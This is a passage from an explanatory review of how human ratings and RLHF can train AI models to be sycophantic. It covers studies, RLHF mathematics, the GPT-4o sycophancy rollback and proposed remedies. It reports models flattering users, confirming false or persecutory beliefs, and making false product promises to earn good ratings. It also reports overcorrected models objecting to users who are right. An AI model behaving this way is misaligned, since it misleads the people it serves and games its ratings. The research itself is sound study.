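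### Thumbs-up ratings of Claude

Ratings from ordinary use are less artificial than paid annotators' ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025.

A language model flagged conversations with *disempowerment potential*, meaning that the conversation could give the user false beliefs, or that the user was leaving moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

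Only part of this finding concerns pushback. In some flagged conversations, Claude emphatically confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them, when it should have expressed doubt. In others, Claude wrote a romantic message for the user to send, as the user had asked. A high rating for the message shows that people like getting what they asked for, but they might have been just as happy if Claude had also raised a concern.

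The ratings suggest that many people don't notice or mind a lack of pushback. They can't show how much people would have minded pushback, because users rated whole conversations and didn't see an alternative response. People who rely heavily on Claude may also rate it higher whatever it does.

Users gave lower ratings than average when conversations showed that they had acted on Claude's advice, which they often regretted doing, but higher ratings than average when they had come to believe something false. Users' ratings can only reflect the harms they have recognised and the corrections whose benefit they have seen.

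### Praise and complaints inside conversations

Most users never press a rating button, but many give feedback in their next message, for example by thanking the assistant, rephrasing the question or pointing out a mistake. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such messages in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection of conversations from Chatbot Arena.

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations. More than half of these messages contained feedback, and most of it was negative. Praise was rare and tended to follow slightly more toxic requests. Users often praised the assistant for complying with an inappropriate request, so a developer who encouraged every praised response could reward an assistant for failing to object to such requests.

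Complaints are also hard to interpret. The researchers count a message as negative feedback whenever the user says the response was wrong, even if the user is mistakenly disputing a good correction. Since people in Huang's study objected more often to correct challenges than to incorrect endorsements, a system that treated every objection as a sign of a bad response would score the incorrect endorsements higher.

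Detecting feedback automatically adds more errors. In the fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only about 36% of the feedback, and about 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

The content of a user's complaint may be more useful for training a model than the fact that they complained. Liu and colleagues used the content of negative feedback to produce better responses, then trained a model on them. The model did better on a test with short questions, but not on one with longer, more complex questions.

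Outright refusals do not seem to explain most complaints. They made up less than 3% of the sampled responses and were about as common before praise as before complaints. But refusing a request is different from correcting a user, and the study did not separately measure how people reacted to corrections.

### How large the penalty is

The agreeability margin mixes useful disagreement with unnecessary disagreement. To separate them, Bhattacharjee and colleagues also recorded when a response failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting and when it strongly challenged a valid one. The table shows how often people chose the better response when only one of the two made a given error, calculated from their figures.

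| Only one response made this error | Chose the other response: HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when it should have objected | 42% | 45% | 50% |
| Objected when the user was right | 59% | 74% | 61% |

If people ignored these errors, every figure would be about 50%. Useful disagreement therefore carried a modest penalty of about eight percentage points in HH-RLHF and five in Chatbot Arena, and almost none in Community Alignment. People penalized unjustified objections more heavily, especially in Chatbot Arena, so some of their apparent dislike of disagreement is a reasonable response to objections that were wrong to make.

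The penalty on useful disagreement may be larger than the figure in the first row. Any pairs the grader put in the wrong category would tend to push the figures towards 50%. The laboratory experiments described earlier also found clearer differences in ratings, but they made some assistants much more agreeable than others, whereas the two responses in many pairs in the preference data hardly differed.

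The evidence of a large penalty for disagreement is strongest for moral and interpersonal claims by Chatbot Arena users, who were voting on replies to their own messages. Defensive users also seem to favour agreement more than users who invite criticism do. But many Chatbot Arena users come to test models, so they may make some claims they don't believe to see whether the model will agree.

The evidence is less consistent for plain factual mistakes. Most of Sharma and colleagues' crowd-workers chose a correction with an explanation over a persuasive falsehood, while the American annotators in Community Alignment tended to prefer responses that agreed with invalid factual claims. Someone who wants a truthful assistant can still choose a wrong answer because they think it is right, so these choices do not prove that people prefer comfort to truth.

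## How ratings can train an assistant out of disagreeing

In the preference data, people penalised useful disagreement by only a few percentage points. Training can turn a preference that small into a strong habit, because it adjusts the assistant to raise its score rather than to match how often people choose each kind of answer.

### From comparisons to behaviour

Developers commonly train assistants with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, which has three steps. In the first step, raters choose between answers. If a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for a quiz question about it, one answer might accept the claim and another might say that the capital is Canberra.

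Next, the developer trains a reward model on many such choices. The difference between the scores, or *rewards*, that it gives two answers should predict how often people prefer one to the other. The usual formula is the *Bradley-Terry model*:

probability of preferring answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Equal rewards predict that people will choose A half the time. A gap of 0.3 in A's favor predicts that they will choose it 57% of the time, and a gap of 1 predicts 73%.

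Finally, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. No rater has to read these answers, so if the reward model has learned to score agreement higher, the assistant can become more likely to agree with users even on subjects the raters never saw.

### When optimisation raises agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when the last step makes an assistant more sycophantic. They write *x* for the user's message, *y* for an answer and *r*(*x*, *y*) for its reward. The probability that the assistant gives that answer before this step is π_base(*y* | *x*). They consider messages in which the user is wrong, and set *A*(*x*, *y*) to 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them.

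Developers want high rewards without changing the assistant beyond recognition, so the training goal includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A number called β sets the balance, and a larger β means a stronger push towards high rewards. The ideal result is:

π_β(*y* | *x*) = π_base(*y* | *x*) × e^(β*r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*

*Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, training multiplies each answer's original probability by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward. The resulting change in agreement is:

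change in probability of agreeing = Cov(*A*(*x*, *y*), e^(β*r*(*x*, *y*))) / *Z*

The covariance is positive, and agreement rises, when the average multiplier is larger for agreeing answers than for correcting ones; agreement falls when it is smaller. When β is small, comparing the average rewards of the two groups is enough to tell whether agreement will rise or fall.

### A worked example

Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 57% of the time, which is close to the rates in HH-RLHF (58%) and Chatbot Arena (55%) when only one response wrongly agreed. In the Bradley-Terry model, that is a reward gap of about 0.3. Suppose also that the starting model gives one of only two answers about the capital of Australia, each half the time.

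Training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.3β). At β = 5 this factor is about 4.5, so an assistant that agreed half the time before training agrees 82% of the time afterward. At β = 10 the factor is about 20, and the assistant agrees 95% of the time. The table also shows results for a starting model that rarely agrees with the false claim.

| Agreed before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
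|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 82% | 95% |
| 5% | 7% | 19% | 51% |
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 17% |

If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the trained model matches the raters' split only when β = 1. Training that optimizes more strongly for the ratings turns a slight majority into near unanimity. A starting model that almost always gives the correct answer changes much less, although a 1% chance of a wrong answer can still grow to 17%.

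The values of β are illustrative and were not measured in a deployed assistant. They only have meaning relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. The formula also describes perfect optimisation, while real training stops early, uses imperfect algorithms and often combines several rewards. Any of these could weaken or reverse the effect.

Real answers also differ in other ways besides whether they agree. Suppose that every correction has a reward of 0, while 99% of agreeing answers have a reward of −0.2 and the other 1%, which are unusually charming, have a reward of 1. Corrections then have the higher average reward. If the assistant starts out agreeing half the time, it ends up agreeing 46% of the time at β = 1 but 65% at β = 5, because the exponential gives the few charming answers much more weight. A developer who checked only average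 rewards would miss this shift towards agreement.

Instead of retraining the model, some systems have it write several answers and show the user the one with the highest reward. If agreeing answers always score slightly higher than corrections, the user sees a correction only when every draft is one. With four drafts from a model that is equally likely to agree or correct, the user would see an agreeing answer 94% of the time, however small the difference in reward.

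### The rater bias behind it

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each such pair, they take the probability *P* that raters prefer the agreeing answer, convert it to log-odds and average the results:

*B*(*x*) = average of ln(*P* / (1 − *P*))

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices accurately, the average reward is higher for agreement exactly when *B*(*x*) is positive. If the model fits badly, *B*(*x*) has to be large enough to outweigh the errors.

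*B*(*x*) can be negative even when raters usually choose agreement. Suppose they compare each of ten agreeing answers with the same correction. They prefer each of the first nine to the correction 60% of the time, but choose the tenth, which is blatantly flattering, only 1% of the time. The agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, yet *B*(*x*) is about −0.09, so the correction has a slightly higher average reward. This happens because the raters' strong dislike of the tenth answer outweighs their mild preference for the other nine.

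Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If they share the mistake, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the message also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that using raters who did not write the messages would produce less sycophantic assistants, but did not test this. The margins in the preference data were largest where people rated replies to their own messages, which fits the conjecture, but the datasets differed in too many other ways to settle the question.

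Researchers tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and had a model write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it. The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but gave the endorsements a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of them.

These scores also predicted the effect of optimisation. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This supports the mechanism, but the researchers measured the gap using answers they had instructed a model to write, and a model's spontaneous answers might score differently.

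### A penalty for agreeing with false claims

The same analysis suggests a correction. When the user is wrong, the developer subtracts a penalty λ(*x*) from the reward of any answer that agrees:

corrected reward = *r*(*x*, *y*) − λ(*x*)*A*(*x*, *y*)

Shapira and colleagues prove that one size of penalty prevents training from increasing agreement while changing the trained assistant as little as possible:

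λ*(*x*) = max{0, (1/β) ln(*m*₁ / *m*₀)}

Here *m*₁ is the average multiplier for agreeing answers and *m*₀ is the average for correcting ones. In the worked example, *m*₁ / *m*₀ is e^(0.3β), so the penalty is 0.3 for any value of β. This cancels the gap, and the assistant goes back to agreeing half the time. The penalty keeps training from making sycophancy worse, but it doesn't reduce the sycophancy that was there before training.

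The researchers have not trained an assistant with this exact penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when a system chose the best of several answers. The penalty is difficult to apply in practice because the developer needs a reliable way to tell that the user is wrong and that the answer agrees. An answer can imply agreement by what it leaves out, and training against an imperfect detector may teach an assistant to agree in ways the detector misses.

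### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had reason to expect this to help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

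Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal favours a correction by 0.4 and users' ratings favour agreement by 0.6. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the weighted total favours correction by 0.2. If the weights are equal, it favours agreement by 0.1. With β = 10, an assistant that started out equally likely to correct or agree would end up agreeing 12% of the time under the first weighting and 73% under the second, even though users' preferences are the same in both cases.

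OpenAI does not blame the ratings alone. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the problem once they were combined. The company does not report how much each one mattered.

OpenAI had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse but no evidence that it generally did. A later experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues makes such an effect more plausible. They gave 14 models a short profile of an invented user directly before that user's message, and inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profile had this effect without any further training, so ratings are not the only possible source of excessive agreement.

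OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. The company decided to trust the users' response over the testers' doubts.

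The user tests relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side choices, the same kinds of judgement that can reward agreement in training. If users' preference for agreement had made the model too agreeable, the same preference would also have made the change look like an improvement in the tests.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving and changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI later said it would add tests for sycophancy and block releases over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good.

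Training on long-term satisfaction may not fully solve the problem. In the three-week experiment described earlier, people felt more understood by a sycophantic chatbot over time, so a developer who waited a few weeks before asking for ratings could still reward sycophancy.

### When a language model does the rating

Developers can replace human raters with a language model that scores answers against a written rubric. This removes the human rater's wish for approval, but the rubric can reintroduce a preference for agreement.

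Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote the rubrics from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. Even so, the supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric had the judge favour answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a second rubric that prioritised the opposite.

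The researchers then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, for 1,000 steps. At each step, the model wrote several answers to a prompt, the judge scored them, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement afterwards |
|---|---|
| Emphasised the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Emphasised the opposite | 36.93% |

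The gap between the paired rubrics was 2.95 percentage points. It was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at almost six points. It also grew during training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500, as we would expect if optimisation was amplifying a bias in the judge's scores.

About two points of the gap came from emphasising the value and one from emphasising its opposite, so the harm relative to a neutral judge was small. The researchers had also searched for values likely to cause the problem. When they picked 20 values at random, some rubrics increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows that training with a well-meant rubric can make a model agree too much, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in commercial training.

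### Training for warmth

Training can make an assistant more sycophantic even without ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had a model rewrite the assistant's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies.

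The warm versions made more errors than the originals on questions about general knowledge, medicine and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. In one test message, the user said they were feeling down and thought the Earth was flat. The warm models were more likely than the originals to sympathise and then agree.

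Most of the models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable. Retraining itself was not the cause either. Three of the models were also retrained on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style, and their error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the original models' to 3 points higher.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm language and accommodating behaviour tend to occur together in the human writing that models learn from, so strengthening one strengthens the other. Earlier experiments found that people can take a polite correction well, so warmth and disagreement can be compatible. But these results show that a developer who trains a model only for warmth can't count on it to keep disagreeing with users.

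Prompting a model to be warm may be safer than training it to be. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, an earlier version of the study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) gave two of the models a system prompt with the same instructions about warmth. Errors also rose, but the increase was smaller and less consistent than after training.

### Rating advice after the outcome

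In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed raters the outcome of the advice before asking for a rating. In their main task, a chatbot advises a shopper who needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the specifications. A chatbot that falsely promises 8K may get a good rating at the end of the conversation, but not after the television arrives.

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and might expose people to harm, so the researchers had a language model play the shopper, simulate what happened after the purchase, and then rate the advice. Because the simulation used the facts about the products, the chatbot could no longer improve its rating by raising false hopes.

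The researchers tested whether this helped real people by having 200 participants shop with a chatbot trained either on immediate ratings or on ratings made after the simulated outcome. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The utility score is −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it rises to 1 as the price falls to the lowest available.

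| Result for real shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would not have known that one chatbot was misleading its customers.

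The shoppers lacked information but were not mistaken about anything, so the experiment tests honesty about bad news more than pushback. The chatbot trained on later ratings did modestly better on a separate sycophancy test, where lower scores are better. It scored 0.667, compared with 0.700 for the other chatbot and 0.685 for the model before training.

The method also works best when the outcome is visible. Participants who didn't buy anything learned nothing more before their second rating. Someone who follows a warning and keeps their job may never find out how badly quitting would have gone. An accurate simulation could show them. A dispute with a friend may have no outcome that anyone can simulate with confidence.

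### Changing the data or the instructions

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even if much of the agreement in preference data is warranted, a model trained on it might learn that agreement is good in general. They suggest checking how often the preferred response agrees with valid claims and how often it agrees with invalid ones, then giving more weight to the cases where correction was needed. They did not train a model on data reweighted this way.

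Suppose that 80% of users' claims are right, and that raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 65% of the time when the user is right and 45% when the user is wrong. Agreement then wins 61% of the time overall, so a reward model that can't distinguish right claims from wrong ones will favour agreement everywhere. Giving right and wrong claims equal weight lowers the figure to 55%, but the model still favours agreement, even for wrong claims, where raters preferred corrections. Rebalancing reduces the problem, but a reward model that can detect false claims would solve it.

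Training reward models to be less sycophantic can overshoot human preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes reward models that were given extra examples in which the less sycophantic answer won. Their mismatch with human preferences on sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because they already favoured sycophantic answers less than people did and the extra training widened the gap. This isn't necessarily a failure, since people's preferences may themselves be too sycophantic.

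Developers could also change what they ask raters to do. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends separate ratings for separate qualities, or explicit priorities such as accuracy over fluency, because raters interpret words like "helpful" differently. *Beacon* (2025), a test of sycophancy, instructed its annotators to reward careful, evidence-based reasoning over polish and tone. Sensible instructions alone don't establish how an assistant trained on the resulting ratings would behave. The judge-rubric experiment provides more direct evidence, because changing only the instructions altered the trained model's behaviour, though its raters were not human.

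*Beacon* prompts GPT-4o, acting as a judge, to give lower scores to answers that are non-committal or overly cautious. This might discourage evasive agreement, but an assistant trained on such scores could also learn to sound certain when it should admit doubt.

### When a remedy rewards needless objection

An assistant could score perfectly on a test of sycophancy by disagreeing with everyone. Suppose a developer can't tell which users are right, so it penalises all agreement. Before the penalty, agreeing earns 0.5 more reward than disagreeing when the user is right, and 0.3 more when the user is wrong. The table assumes that the assistant is equally likely to agree or disagree before training, and that β = 10.

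| Penalty on every agreeing answer | Agrees when the user is right | Agrees when the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 5% |

The largest penalty nearly eliminates sycophancy, but it also makes the assistant object to almost three-quarters of correct claims. A single penalty can't fix this, because it lowers the reward for agreeing by the same amount whether or not the claim is correct.

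Experiments on small models have found that training an assistant to hold its ground also makes it ignore good evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often models dropped a right answer when a user merely doubted it, and how often models corrected a wrong answer when given a reference note. They then trained four models to resist unsupported pressure, using four sets of questions.

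The training made three of the models give in less often on all four sets. In 9 of those 12 cases, the models also became worse at using evidence. In the most extreme case, a Llama model gave in 33 percentage points less often but used the evidence to correct itself about 50 points less often. Training on both skills together helped but did not always remove the conflict between them.

Larger commercial models show a similar pattern. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) gave models a conflicting answer from either the user or a source described as trustworthy. Half the time, the suggested answer was right and the model's own was wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and the trustworthy source's 98% of the time. Opus looks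 far less sycophantic, but it also rejected many correct answers.

The same experiments cast some doubt on the idea that models agree with users to win approval. Models followed a user's mistake about equally often whether the user or only a private grader was supposed to see the answer. They also followed credible sources more than users. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad conclude that factual sycophancy comes from giving a user's claim too much weight as evidence. If so, changing how people rate answers may not remove all of it.

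A model may be able to resist pressure from users and still accept valid corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a method that made models more resistant to sycophancy. When these models were wrong and the user tentatively offered the right answer, they accepted it 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the measured conflict between resisting pressure and correcting errors depends on how much a model is allowed to write before it answers. A model that can work through the question first may be better at telling a sound objection from a stubborn one.
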